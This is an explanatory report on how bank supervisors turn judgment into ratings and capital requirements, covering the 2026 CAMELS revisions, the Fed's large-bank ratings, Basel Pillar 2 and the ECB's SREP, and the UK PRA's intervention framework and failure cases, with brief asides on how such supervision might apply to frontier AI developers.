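In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, an opinion article for *American Banker*, Rossi (2026) argued that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. The FFIEC acknowledged a version of this risk in its notice, warning that a bank might neglect some risk management practices if they no longer affected its rating, and that the revised ratings might contain less information. It also cited research in which the existing ratings gave supervisors more information about bank failure than balance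 sheets alone. The agencies nonetheless expected these drawbacks to be modest, because they believed the revision would tie ratings more closely to safety.

Much depends on how examiners apply the phrase "material financial risk". Strictly, it covers risks that have not yet caused a loss. An examiner could conclude that a bank with healthy profits is in serious danger because nobody is checking its loans, and could rate its management 3. But the examiner would have to explain how the weakness creates a financial risk and why that risk is material. This would be hardest before the weakness shows up in the accounts, which is when a management rating adds the most information.

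The proposal did not define "material financial risk". Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors all told the FFIEC that this would cause problems. They had different reasons to worry, since a vague test could let an examiner call almost anything material, or let a bank dispute almost any downgrade. The American Fintech Council asked for a definition so that different teams of examiners would treat similar banks alike. Hogan Lovells (2026), in *Banking agencies propose revisions to CAMELS rating system*, observed that examiners would still need substantial judgment to decide what creates a material financial risk. The proposal would therefore shift some of the examiners' discretion from judging whether a bank is well run to judging whether a weakness matters financially, which is a narrower question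 but also has no formula to answer it.

The proposal would also limit examiners' discretion over which factors to consider. The 1996 text lets them consider factors beyond those listed for each component. The proposal would allow this only in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had evolved, and examiners should document and explain the extra factor. They would also have to disregard reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity drives customers away. Findings from specialist reviews of subjects such as money laundering or information systems would count only if they affected the bank's financial condition, posed a material financial risk or revealed significant breaches of the law.

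According to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*, the industry asked for tighter restrictions on downgrades and suggested that the agencies might abolish the management rating altogether. Without that rating, examiners would presumably still notice bad managers, but they would have to express their concern through another score, such as asset quality, that is harder to lower before losses appear.

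To the extent that a test of material financial risk works, it does so because a bank has a financial condition that examiners can describe and that weak management could damage. Without an agreed equivalent for AI, officials rating the management of a frontier developer could judge it on its own merits, roughly as the 1996 text does, or first try to settle what counts as a material risk from AI. They would have to settle that before they could apply a test like the 2026 one.

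### The final version

The FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions to CAMELS on 4 December. They keep the basic structure of six components and a composite rating, and focus the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. Bowman said that "clear, specific factors" would help supervisors and banks concentrate on material risks. The announcement does not describe any change from the May proposal or define material financial risk.

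The FFIEC can only recommend that its members adopt the new system. In December 1996, it asked them to adopt that year's revision within two weeks. The OCC, at least, will take longer this time. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that Gould expects to issue the OCC's own proposal shortly, and that OCC examiners will apply the existing system until the agency adopts a revision. If the Fed or the FDIC moves faster, two similar banks could temporarily receive different ratings because they have different charters, an inconsistency that a common system was meant to prevent.

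The older definitions may now matter less in practice. In August the OCC and the FDIC finalised separate standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Gould has also said that OCC examiners will concentrate on issues that materially affect a bank's safety. An examiner could therefore apply the 1996 definitions while looking for a narrower set of problems.

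### The Federal Reserve's ratings for large groups

The Federal Reserve had already weakened the link between governance and "well managed" status for the largest banking groups. It rates holding companies with at least $100 billion of assets under a separate system, while their subsidiary banks receive CAMELS ratings. Orrick's *Fed Finalizes Changes to the Supervisory Rating Framework* lists the system's three components as capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Each component receives one of four grades ("broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" or "deficient-2"), and there is no composite rating.

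In November 2025 the Fed relaxed its test for whether a group counts as "well managed". Previously, a group needed one of the two better grades on all three components. According to PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers* (2025), from 16 January 2026 it has needed them on only two, provided that the remaining grade is no worse than deficient-1. A group with sound capital and liquidity can therefore be "well managed" with a deficient-1 grade for governance and controls. The Fed also dropped its presumption that a deficient-1 grade should lead to formal enforcement, but kept it for deficient-2.

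The new rule treats the three components alike, so a group with deficient capital could benefit too. But it probably helps most with governance, where examiners have the fewest numbers to rely on. In a letter quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the American Bankers Association and BPI complained that a poor overall result often reflected one isolated deficiency "based on a subjective assessment". Bowman agreed that a bank's rating should reflect its overall safety and soundness.

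Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, opposed the change when the Fed proposed it. He said it would "fundamentally change" what well managed means and increase risk to the banking system, according to regreport.info's *Controversial rating framework easing ‘well-managed’ score for large BHCs finalized by Fed* (2025). He also objected to losing the presumption behind a deficient-1 grade, which had put pressure on firms to correct serious deficiencies.

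Barr is right about the term, since a group with deficient governance and controls is not "well managed" in any ordinary sense, whatever its capital. Bowman has a reasonable argument about the consequences, because a group that could absorb large losses may not deserve the same restrictions as one that couldn't. Easing the restrictions without changing the label would have addressed her argument, but the statute ties the restrictions to the label.

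Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, reported in June that roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets were well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Some banks may have fixed their problems, but the Fed also changed its definition of "well managed" between the two dates, so we can't conclude from the increase that large banks are better run.

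## How does Pillar 2 turn judgment into a capital requirement?

A poor CAMELS rating limits what a bank may do. When European supervisors have doubts about a bank, they can also order it to hold a set amount of extra capital, for example because it lends too much to one industry or because its directors do not understand its risks. US agencies have had a similar power over individual banks since 1983, and for much of the 2010s the Federal Reserve could reject a large bank's capital plan on qualitative grounds. But European supervisors are more systematic and review every large bank's requirement each year.

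The power comes from the Basel framework, which central banks and supervisors agree on through the Basel Committee. Pillar 1 consists of formulas that apply to all banks, including the risk weights and the 8% minimum ratio. Pillar 2, introduced with Basel II in 2004, is the supervisor's review of each bank. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory review process*, this review is meant to ensure that banks have enough capital and liquidity for all their risks, especially those that Pillar 1 does not fully capture.

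### What the formulas leave out

According to the Basel Committee's *Four key principles* (2019), Pillar 1 is meant to be enough for a bank with good internal controls, a well-diversified mix of risks and a business that the formulas cover well. Many banks lack at least one of these.

Interest-rate risk is the clearest gap in Pillar 1, which requires banks to hold capital against it for the assets they trade, but not for the loans and bonds they intend to keep. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $6 of capital, and $20 of the assets are ten-year Treasury bonds that pay 2% a year. If market rates rise to 5%, the bonds will be worth about $15.40. The bank has lost about $4.60, or three-quarters of its capital, on an asset with a risk weight of zero. It may never have to record the loss if it can keep the bonds until they mature, but it will have to if depositors withdraw their money and it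 needs to sell the bonds.

The formulas also largely ignore concentration. The capital required for a loan doesn't depend on what else the bank owns, so a bank that lends $1 million to each of 100 unrelated companies needs the same capital as one that lends $100 million to a single company of the same quality. If each company has a 1% chance of defaulting, the second bank has a 1% chance that its whole portfolio will default, while the first has almost none. Separate rules limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower, but a bank can stay within them and still lend almost entirely to one industry or region.

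A bank's business model and governance are harder to put into a formula. No risk weight changes when the bank's main source of profit is disappearing, or when its board cannot stand up to the chief executive. The Basel Committee accepts that strategic and reputational risks are "not easily measurable" and asks the industry to get better at managing them. It still wants each bank's capital to reflect the adequacy of its risk management and controls, so someone has to decide how much more capital a bank with poor controls should hold.

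Supervisors may also find that Pillar 1 covers a risk but understates it. For instance, a company without a credit rating gets a standard risk weight, and the bank is supposed to ask whether the company is riskier than that weight implies.

### The four principles and the annual review

The Committee's standard rests on four principles:

1. A bank should have a process for assessing how much capital its risks call for, and a strategy for maintaining that capital.
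2. Supervisors should review the bank's assessment and act if they are not satisfied with it.
3. Supervisors should expect banks to operate above the minimum ratios, and should be able to require it.
4. Supervisors should intervene early, before capital falls below what the bank's risks call for, and should demand rapid action if it does.

The process starts with the bank, which knows its own business better than any outsider. The bank has to list its material risks, estimate the capital needed to cover each one, and test the total against severe but plausible events. But it also has a reason to produce a low estimate, since most banks regard extra capital as expensive.

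Supervisors then check this assessment by inspecting the bank, questioning its managers and reading its auditors' work. They need to examine the assumptions closely, because an error in one can greatly change the result. They can also check whether the bank uses the same risk measures to set limits for its staff and judge its business lines, because a model built only to show supervisors deserves less trust than one the bank uses to run its business. The Basel Committee wants this review to focus on the quality of the bank's risk management, without supervisors doing the managers' job.

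The bank can then respond. In 2025 the ECB sent banks its draft decisions by the end of July and its final ones by the end of October, for requirements that applied from January 2026. The dialogue doesn't always change the outcome. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO reported that its final requirement matched the preliminary one it had disclosed with its second-quarter results.

These steps include no method for converting supervisors' findings into a number, so each authority has to devise its own. *Pillar 2 framework* (2019), a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, describes the standard as based on principles and on "sound supervisory judgment". The Committee's *SRP99 Application guidance* (2019) states that supervision is "not an exact science" and that some discretion is inevitable.

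### Scores and add-ons at the ECB

The ECB calls its annual review the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, or SREP. Supervisors score four elements:

- the bank's business model
- its internal governance and risk management
- its risks to capital, which include credit, market, operational and interest-rate risk
- its risks to liquidity and funding

They combine these into an overall score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), and can add a plus or minus to scores of 2 and 3. No bank scored 1 in 2023, 2024 or 2025. According to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), the average in 2025 was 2.5 and roughly a quarter of banks scored 3 or worse. Three-quarters of banks kept their score from the year before. Governance scores were worse than average, partly because some boards were not effective enough and some banks could not assemble reliable data on their own risks.

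The review produces two capital figures. The Pillar 2 requirement (P2R) is legally binding and covers risks that Pillar 1 misses or understates. Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) is the further capital that the ECB expects a bank to hold to get through a severe downturn. The ECB bases the guidance on a stress test, which estimates how far each bank's capital ratio would fall in such a downturn, and supervisors then adjust the result for each bank. A bank that falls short of its guidance breaks no rule and faces no automatic penalty, but it can expect its supervisors to ask what it plans to do.

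The ECB publishes each bank's binding requirement but not its guidance, though some banks disclose both. Artea bankas (2025), in Lithuania, announced a requirement of 2.55% of risk-weighted assets for 2026 and guidance of 1.75%. The requirement had fallen by 0.01 percentage points since the previous review. Much of a figure like 2.55% depends on a judgment that nobody could make to two decimal places.

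For 2026, the average requirement was about 2.1% and the average guidance 1.1%. The requirement includes small add-ons for specific weaknesses. Nine banks had one because they had not set aside enough money for bad loans, down from 16 a year earlier, and six had one for careless lending to heavily indebted companies, down from nine (ECB). The add-ons for bad loans ranged from 0.03% to 0.18% of risk-weighted assets, and those for lending to indebted companies from 0.1% to 0.2%. Another 14 banks had to meet a higher leverage ratio, which the ECB sets separately from the risk-weighted requirements.

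### A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets

The table applies the ECB's averages for 2026 to a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. It also includes buffers, which are layers of common equity that a bank may use in bad times if it accepts limits on dividends and bonuses. In the table, their size is the ECB's average total of 15.6% minus the other layers.

| Layer | Capital | Of which common equity | Basis |
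|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum (8%) | €8.0bn | €4.5bn | Formula |
| Pillar 2 requirement (2.1%) | €2.1bn | €1.2bn | Judgment about this bank |
| Buffers (4.4%) | €4.4bn | €4.4bn | Mostly common rules and decisions about the wider economy |
| Binding total (14.5%) | €14.5bn | €10.1bn | |
| Pillar 2 guidance (1.1%) | €1.1bn | €1.1bn | Stress test adjusted by judgment, not binding |
| Total (15.6%) | €15.6bn | €11.2bn | |

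Judgment about this particular bank accounts for €3.2 billion, about a fifth of the total, and €1.1 billion of that is only guidance. The Pillar 1 figure also involves some judgment, because large banks calculate some of their risk weights with their own models, which supervisors must approve. National authorities also use discretion in setting some of the buffers, but they mostly consider the state of the economy or a bank's importance to it, not how well the bank is run.

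If the bank had €15 billion of capital, it would meet its binding total but fall €600 million short of its guidance, which would lead to a conversation with its supervisors. At €14 billion, it would have used part of its buffers, and limits on dividends would apply automatically. Below €10.1 billion, it would breach its combined Pillar 1 and Pillar 2 requirement. A supervisor's opinion of the bank therefore affects the capital level at which fixed legal consequences begin.

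Changes to a single bank's requirement can be significant. The ECB raised ABN AMRO's from 2.25% to 2.60% for 2026, mainly because of its interest-only mortgages, on which borrowers repay none of the loan until the end of the term. An increase of that size would add €350 million to the required capital of the bank in the table. Requirements also fall. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Gruppo BCC Iccrea* reported in October 2026 that the requirement for Iccrea, an Italian group of cooperative banks, would be 2.05% in 2027, down from 2.25% in 2026 and 2.52% in 2025. With 8% for Pillar 1 and 3.6% for buffers, Iccrea's binding total will be 13.65%.

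### The UK's charge for weak governance

The PRA, which bases much of its supervision on judgment, also sets two layers of Pillar 2 capital. Pillar 2A is binding and covers risks that Pillar 1 misses or understates, including concentration, interest-rate risk outside trading and the chance that the bank will have to top up its staff pension scheme. The PRA publishes a method for each of the main risks. For concentration, it calculates an index of how unevenly a bank's loans are spread across borrowers, industries and regions. The index indicates a range for the add-on, and supervisors then choose a figure.

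The PRA buffer sits on top and resembles the ECB's guidance. It covers the capital a bank would lose in a severe but plausible downturn, beyond what the general buffers already cover. A bank can use its PRA buffer without breaking a rule, but it has to explain how it will rebuild the buffer.

The PRA can increase this buffer if it finds significant weaknesses in a bank's risk management and governance. Under the policy that took effect in 2016, the increase is between 10% and 40% of the common equity that the bank needs for Pillar 1 and Pillar 2A. For example, a UK bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a Pillar 2A requirement of 2.1%, or £2.1 billion, needs £4.5 billion of common equity for Pillar 1 and about £1.2 billion for Pillar 2A. The increase on that £5.7 billion would be between roughly £0.6 billion and £2.3 billion, which at the top of the range is more than the bank's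 entire Pillar 2A requirement.

This charge converts an opinion about managers into capital more directly than anything else in either system. The arithmetic is simple once supervisors have picked a percentage, but no data shows whether a domineering chief executive warrants a charge of 10% or 40%. The charge is easier to defend as an incentive, since the PRA applies it only until the bank fixes the weakness. It also provides a cushion against losses from poor management in the meantime.

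Capital is well suited to judgment-based supervision because it absorbs losses whatever their cause. A supervisor who can't say how a weak board will lose money can still ask for more capital to protect depositors when it does. Officials with similar doubts about a frontier AI developer's managers would need a different remedy, because a financial reserve might help compensate victims but would not stop a dangerous system from causing harm.

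### Do riskier banks have to hold more?

If Pillar 2 works, a riskier bank should have a noticeably higher capital requirement. In May 2023 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, reported that the ECB did not impose proportionately higher requirements on banks that faced higher risks. The audit covered the ECB's supervision of credit risk, mainly in the 2021 review. The ECB's method gave supervisors a range for each bank, and for riskier banks they tended to choose figures towards the bottom of it.

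Suppose, for example, that the range is 1.5% to 2.25% for a fairly safe bank and 2.25% to 3.25% for a risky one. Supervisors could choose 2.2% for the safe bank and 2.3% for the risky one. Both figures are within their ranges, but the two banks would have almost the same requirement. If each bank had €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference would be only €100 million.

The ECB has defended its approach by saying that capital is only one of its tools. The Basel standard supports this argument, warning that more capital is not always the permanent solution to a bank's difficulties. Extra capital does not repair a bad computer system. A weak bank may also be unable to raise capital on reasonable terms, so a higher requirement could force it to cut lending. In 2025 the ECB gave 100 banks qualitative measures, which are instructions to correct particular weaknesses. Of these measures,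 40% concerned credit risk.

The defence would be stronger if the riskiest banks clearly received more of these instructions. Banks with a score of 3- received six new measures on average in 2025, but the ECB reported a lower average for riskier banks. It said these banks were already under its most intensive supervision, so the priority was to make them carry out earlier instructions. That explanation is plausible but hard for outsiders to verify, and the auditors had also criticised the ECB for being slow to escalate when banks' weaknesses persisted.

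More recent figures on capital are ambiguous too. The part of the requirement that banks must meet with common equity was between 1.1% and 1.4% of risk-weighted assets for the middle half of banks in 2026, the narrowest spread in recent years. Banks' scores have also moved towards the middle, so a risk-based system should produce some narrowing, but so would supervisors' reluctance to move far from the average. The ECB's breakdown by type of bank is also inconclusive. Small market lenders had relatively weak scores and relatively high requirements, as they should. Retail and consumer lenders also had weak scores, but the ECB did not list them among the groups with high requirements.

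Banks complain instead that they cannot tell how the ECB gets from its scores to their requirement. Under the Basel guidance, a supervisor that sets a requirement above the minimum should tell the bank which risks led to it. The ECB evidently gave ABN AMRO such an explanation about its mortgages. But the add-ons the ECB itemises publicly make up a small part of an average requirement of 2.1%, and the reasons for the rest are mostly in confidential decisions. In the UK, the PRA expects banks to keep their PRA buffer confidential, so investors usually can't see whether a bank faces the charge for weak governance.

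Keeping part of the method private can make it harder for banks to game. A bank that knew exactly how each score affected its capital might try to improve the score instead of reducing the risk, much as banks responded to Basel I by selling 364-day credit lines to stay under its one-year threshold. This justifies withholding some of the calculation in advance, but it is a poor reason not to tell a bank afterwards why its requirement went up.

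The ECB has since revised its method to simplify the calculation and tie a bank's requirement more closely to its risk profile. It introduced the revision in the 2026 review, which set requirements for 2027. It had already shortened its decisions to focus on the main concerns, with the details in an annex. Shorter decisions help with the complaint about opacity only if they give the reasons for the size of the requirement.

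In November the ECB (2026) announced that capital requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027. Il Giornale's *Bce, promosse le banche Ue. Le italiane in prima fila* (2026) reports that the average requirement in common equity remained at 1.2% and the average total, including guidance, was 15.7%. The average score was still 2.5, and the number of banks with qualitative measures fell from 100 to 78. The same review found gaps in cybersecurity or the management of outside suppliers at 92% of banks. Requirements could have risen at risky banks and fallen at safe ones without changing the average, so the average doesn't show whether the new method has addressed the auditors' criticism. Checking this would require comparing each bank's requirement with its score, but the ECB does not publish individual scores.

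## How does the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority supervise by judgment?

The PRA's power to charge a bank for weak governance is part of a wider system in which officials' judgment matters at almost every step. The system dates from April 2013, when Parliament replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA) with two bodies. The PRA began supervising the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began supervising how firms treat their customers. The FSA also had wide discretion but made little use of it at the largest banks before the financial crisis.

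### What went wrong at RBS and HBOS

Royal Bank of Scotland failed in October 2008, and the government eventually injected £45.5 billion to keep it from collapsing. According to the Financial Services Authority (FSA)'s *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), supervisors had paid too little attention to capital, liquidity and the quality of the bank's assets, and had been too reluctant to challenge its managers. They were also short of staff and specialist skills. They had mostly followed the FSA's approach correctly, but the approach itself was flawed.

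The FSA had developed that approach under political pressure for "light touch" regulation. In June 2005 its chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to Prime Minister Tony Blair to assure him that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources US regulators applied to banks of similar size.

Two years later RBS led a bid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO that became one of the main causes of RBS's failure. The information RBS received from ABN AMRO in April 2007 amounted to two lever arch folders and a CD. The FSA never formally considered whether the risks were acceptable, because RBS did not need its approval. The FSA could arguably have blocked the bid indirectly if it had been determined to.

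Weak supervision only partly explains RBS's failure, though. The FSA later estimated that, under the stricter definitions regulators adopted after the crisis, the bank's common equity was about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. The new standard for a bank like RBS was at least 9.5%. If that rule had existed, it would have prevented the bid whatever supervisors thought of it.

HBOS, the owner of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, also failed in October 2008. It had lent heavily against commercial property and relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets. In their November 2015 report, the PRA and the FCA concluded that the board had not kept the bank's pursuit of growth in check, and that the FSA had missed the full extent of the risks because it trusted the bank's managers too much.

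### What the PRA means by judgment

In 2012 the Bank of England promised that the PRA's approach would be "very clearly based on judgement rather than narrowly rules-based". The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) still organises its supervision around the three principles it adopted at the start:

- Supervisors use judgment to decide what risks a bank is running and what it should do about them.
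- They look ahead, so they can act on a problem that has not yet caused a loss.
- They concentrate on the firms and issues that could do most harm to the financial system.

The PRA accepts that some of its judgments will turn out to be wrong. It aims to ensure that a bank can fail without cutting customers off from essential services. It does not try to prevent every failure, and the law explicitly does not require it to.

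The legal basis for these judgments is mainly two sets of broad standards. The Threshold Conditions are the minimum requirements a bank must meet to keep its permission to operate. They include conducting its business prudently and having managers with adequate skill, experience and integrity. The Fundamental Rules are similarly general; Rule 6, for instance, requires a firm to "organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively".

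The PRA does enforce rules as broad as this. In July 2025 it fined the London branch of Barents, a Luxembourg reinsurer, £1,785,000 for breaching Rule 6 and several more specific requirements. According to the PRA's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), the firm had not prepared properly for Brexit, was slow to act on its internal auditors' recommendations and submitted some regulatory reports late. The PRA could therefore support its judgment that the firm was poorly organised with facts that were easy to document.

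The PRA's strongest power over banks is that they need permission to operate. To supervise frontier AI developers in the same way, a government would need an equivalent permission that it could restrict or withdraw.

### The regular assessment

Supervisors first place each firm in one of four categories according to how much disruption it could cause. They use a formula to get a provisional category from the firm's regulatory data, then check it against what they know about the firm. The category largely determines how much attention the firm gets.

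Supervisors then assess the risks the firm faces from its business model and the outside world, and then what reduces those risks: its management, controls, capital, liquidity, ability to keep operating through disruption, and readiness for an orderly failure. Much of this overlaps with CAMELS, but the PRA examines the business model more explicitly. For the most important firms, supervisors make their own projections to judge whether the business plan will work. If they think extra controls cannot make the plan safe enough, they expect the firm to change it.

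When the PRA assesses a bank's management, its supervisors look at whether people in the bank challenge accepted practices and whether the risk staff have real influence over business decisions. The PRA says it has no "right culture" in mind when it makes these assessments.

The PRA brings these assessments together at an internal Periodic Summary Meeting, which until recently it held every year for most large firms. Senior officials agree on the main risks and what the firm should do about them. Risk specialists and advisers who don't supervise the firm day to day examine the conclusions. The PRA then writes to the board, and the firm must put a named senior manager in charge of each problem. Supervisors may also ask how fixing the problem, or failing to, will affect that manager's pay.

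### The five stages of intervention

Supervisors also place every firm on a five-stage scale, the Proactive Intervention Framework, according to how close they think it is to failure.

| Stage | Supervisors' view | What the authorities may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk to the firm's viability | Supervise as normal, including planning for recovery and failure |
| 2 | Moderate risk, because of weaknesses in its finances, risk management or governance | Demand more reports, investigate, and set a deadline for fixing the weaknesses |
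| 3 | The firm's survival is at risk unless it acts | Require new managers or directors, limit dividends and bonuses, restrict activities or growth, and raise capital or liquidity requirements |
| 4 | Imminent risk of failure, with some chance of recovery | Demand larger measures on a short timetable, such as selling assets or the whole firm, while preparing for failure |
| 5 | The firm is in resolution or winding up | Use the Bank of England's powers to manage the failure, and pay or transfer insured deposits |

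The stage measures only the risk of failure, so a small credit union and a global bank can be at the same stage. The PRA's legal powers come from statute, not from the stage, and it can use them early if it doubts that a firm will cooperate.

Under US law, many consequences follow automatically when a bank falls below its minimum capital ratio. UK supervisors must first decide that a firm has deteriorated, then decide which measures are appropriate. They can therefore act while the capital ratio still looks healthy, but nothing forces them to act.

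The PRA does not routinely tell a firm its stage, partly because a leak could cause a run. A US bank knows its CAMELS rating, though the public doesn't. A UK bank can infer a good deal from the letters it receives, but it can't easily dispute an assessment it hasn't seen.

### Outside reviews and binding requirements

If supervisors need more evidence, they can order a review by a "skilled person", usually a professional services company. Either the PRA or the bank hires the reviewer, but the report is always for the PRA. A review may diagnose a problem, monitor it or check that the bank has fixed it. It does not imply that the bank has broken a rule.

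The PRA can also impose a requirement on a single firm or change what the firm is permitted to do. Suppose a bank has trebled its lending to property developers in three years. Its capital is well above the minimum and hardly any of the loans have gone bad, but supervisors suspect it cannot tell which developers are in trouble. They raise this in their annual letter and commission a review of the loan files. The reviewers find that many property valuations are years out of date. The PRA might then ask the bank to stop lending to new developers until it has updated the valuations. If the bank refuses, the PRA can make the request binding.

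The PRA normally has to publish information about a binding requirement, unless publication would be unfair or would endanger the firm. This exception is probably necessary when a bank is already fragile, but it means outsiders see an incomplete record of how the PRA uses its strongest supervisory power.

The National Law Review (2024) describes enforcement, such as fines and bans, as a "hard backstop" for serious breaches, supporting a system led by supervisors. In the year to February 2026, the PRA completed enforcement action against one firm and one individual.

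### Holding managers responsible

None of RBS's top managers faced an FSA penalty over its failure. The FSA's lawyers concluded that the FSA had no reasonable prospect of winning a case against them, because a bad commercial decision was not in itself an offence. The FSA would have had to show that the process behind a decision was clearly deficient or that no reasonable person would have made that decision, judged by what the managers knew at the time. No code defined adequate research for a takeover, and RBS had done about as much as bidders usually did in contested takeovers.

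In his foreword to the Financial Services Authority's account, Adair Turner, the authority's chairman, suggested two ways to make bankers more cautious. Parliament could make executives liable for the results of poor decisions without proof of fault, or regulators could ensure that executives automatically lost money and future jobs if their bank failed. He saw drawbacks in both, including that the first could be unjust to individuals.

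The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is milder than either. The PRA and the FCA must both approve people before they take senior roles, and each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. A manager is at fault if the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but then left the burden of proof with the regulators.

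The regime would have made it easier to establish who at RBS was responsible for what. It would not have settled whether the takeover was reasonable, and it helps only if the bank has broken a requirement.

### Who checks the PRA's judgment?

The Prudential Regulation Committee makes the PRA's most important decisions, including key ones about the largest firms. Its 12 members are five Bank of England staff, the head of the FCA and six people appointed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer. Less senior committees and officials decide routine matters. A separate panel that took no part in the investigation decides contested enforcement cases.

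A bank can object before the PRA decides. The PRA says it considers objections carefully but that firms should not treat the relationship as a negotiation. When it uses its formal powers, it must also give written reasons and invite representations, although it can make a requirement take effect immediately if it reasonably considers this necessary.

The bank can then go to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court that may consider evidence the PRA never saw. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Tribunal's role depends on the type of decision. If the PRA has imposed a fine or another disciplinary penalty, the Tribunal decides for itself what the penalty should be, if any. For a supervisory decision, such as the ban on lending to new developers, the Tribunal can only dismiss the challenge or send the decision back to the PRA. It can rule on the facts, the law, the procedure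 and which considerations were relevant, but the PRA makes the new decision.

The property lender might persuade the Tribunal that supervisors had ignored good evidence about the developers' finances. The PRA would then have to consider that evidence but could still conclude that the lending was unsafe. The Tribunal can therefore correct a poorly reasoned judgment without replacing the supervisors' view of risk with its own.

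Challenges to the PRA rarely reach a full Tribunal hearing. The PRA settled both of its enforcement actions in 2025/26. In one of the few cases that did reach a full hearing, in 2021, the Tribunal rejected the regulators' finding that Stuart Forsyth, the former head of a small Scottish insurer, had acted without integrity. Banks have even less opportunity to challenge ordinary supervision, because a request in a supervisor's letter is not a formal decision. A bank that wanted to appeal would first have to refuse the request, and few would want that argument with an authority that supervises them permanently.

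Other checks apply after the PRA has acted. It must investigate possible regulatory failures and report on them to the Treasury. Its leaders also appear before Parliament's Treasury Committee, which held two sessions on the PRA's general work in 2025/26. People can also complain under a statutory scheme, but the PRA received only six complaints that year, excluded four as out of scope and upheld none.

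### The Co-operative Bank and Wyelands

The Co-operative Bank was an early test of this approach. On 17 June 2013, less than three months after the PRA opened, the bank announced that it needed another £1.5 billion of capital, even though its published capital ratio had been above the minimum. The PRA had estimated how much capital eight large lenders would have left after allowing for likely loan losses, compensation owed to customers and more cautious risk weights, and found that five of them were short by a total of £27.1 billion.

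This forward-looking supervision forced the bank to act while the loans were still going bad. Bondholders exchanged debt for shares and took losses, and taxpayers did not have to rescue the bank.

The FSA's earlier supervision of the bank was worse. Many of the bad loans came from Britannia, a building society that the bank took over in August 2009, so the FSA had almost four years to discover how bad they were. The FSA also approved Paul Flowers as chairman in 2010, although he had little banking experience. The bank pursued a plan to buy 632 branches from Lloyds until April 2013, shortly before it disclosed its shortfall.

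The Treasury ordered an independent review of how the authorities had supervised the bank. Mark Zelmer, a former Canadian supervisor, carried it out, and the government published it in March 2019. The review covers 2008 to 2013, and the FSA supervised the bank for all but the last few months of that period. The case is therefore better evidence about the FSA's attempt to reform itself after the crisis than about the mature PRA.

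The Wyelands Bank case occurred entirely under the PRA. The bank had close ties to the GFG Alliance, a group of companies, and the PRA found serious failings in how the bank calculated its capital, measured its largest exposures and handled conflicts of interest with the group. The bank began to wind down in March 2020 and later repaid its depositors at the PRA's direction.

Depositors got their money back, which is what supervision is supposed to achieve, but holding individuals accountable took much longer. The PRA fined the former chief executive £118,808 in January 2024 and a former non-executive director, George Jay Hambro, £72,000 in April 2025. Hambro's failings dated from July 2017 to February 2020, so they lasted more than two years before the bank closed, and the PRA fined him five years after they ended.

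### Growth as a secondary objective

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the PRA a secondary objective of helping the UK economy compete internationally and grow over the longer term. Safety and soundness still comes first, but growth now has more legal weight than the UK's competitive position had under the FSA, which only had to take that position into account.

The Prudential Regulation Authority applies the new objective when it makes rules and general policies. The objective is not a reason to treat a particular bank leniently. But general policy determines how often supervisors review banks and what they check, and several recent changes affect both.

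In January 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority announced that from 1 March larger firms would begin to move from a yearly Periodic Summary Meeting to one every two years, as some other firms already had. Sam Woods, then its chief executive, said that this would make supervision more efficient, and supervisors will continue to meet firms in between. But officials from outside the supervisory team also test its conclusions at these meetings, so under the new cycle this formal check on supervisors' judgment happens half as often.

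The PRA also commissioned 14 skilled-person reviews in 2025/26, down from 28 a year earlier, and their estimated cost fell from £22.2 million to £7 million. Reviews of governance and individual accountability fell from five to one. One year's figures may just reflect fewer problems, but in 2023 the PRA said it was using these reviews more than in the past.

Rules on pay have loosened as well. In 2011 Turner suggested making bankers wait longer for their bonuses, so they would lose more if the bank failed. In October 2025 the PRA and the FCA cut the bonus deferral period for the most senior bankers from eight years to four.

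Katharine Braddick, who succeeded Woods in July 2026, wants to go further. *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (Norman, 2026) reported in October that the PRA and the FCA planned to end the annual certification of about 139,000 staff below senior management. Firms would only have to notify the FCA of senior non-executive appointments, but core executives would still need approval in advance. The regulators estimate the package will save firms £2 billion over ten years. According to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026), the number of roles that need enhanced checks will fall significantly.

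The loss of prior approval may matter less than it sounds. The FSA approved Flowers as chairman of the Co-operative Bank, but he was not capable of doing the job. The PRA could still fine Hambro even though his type of directorship requires only notification. The main loss is the chance to keep an unsuitable person off a board before they do any harm, and nobody knows how often the approval process achieves that by discouraging weak candidates.

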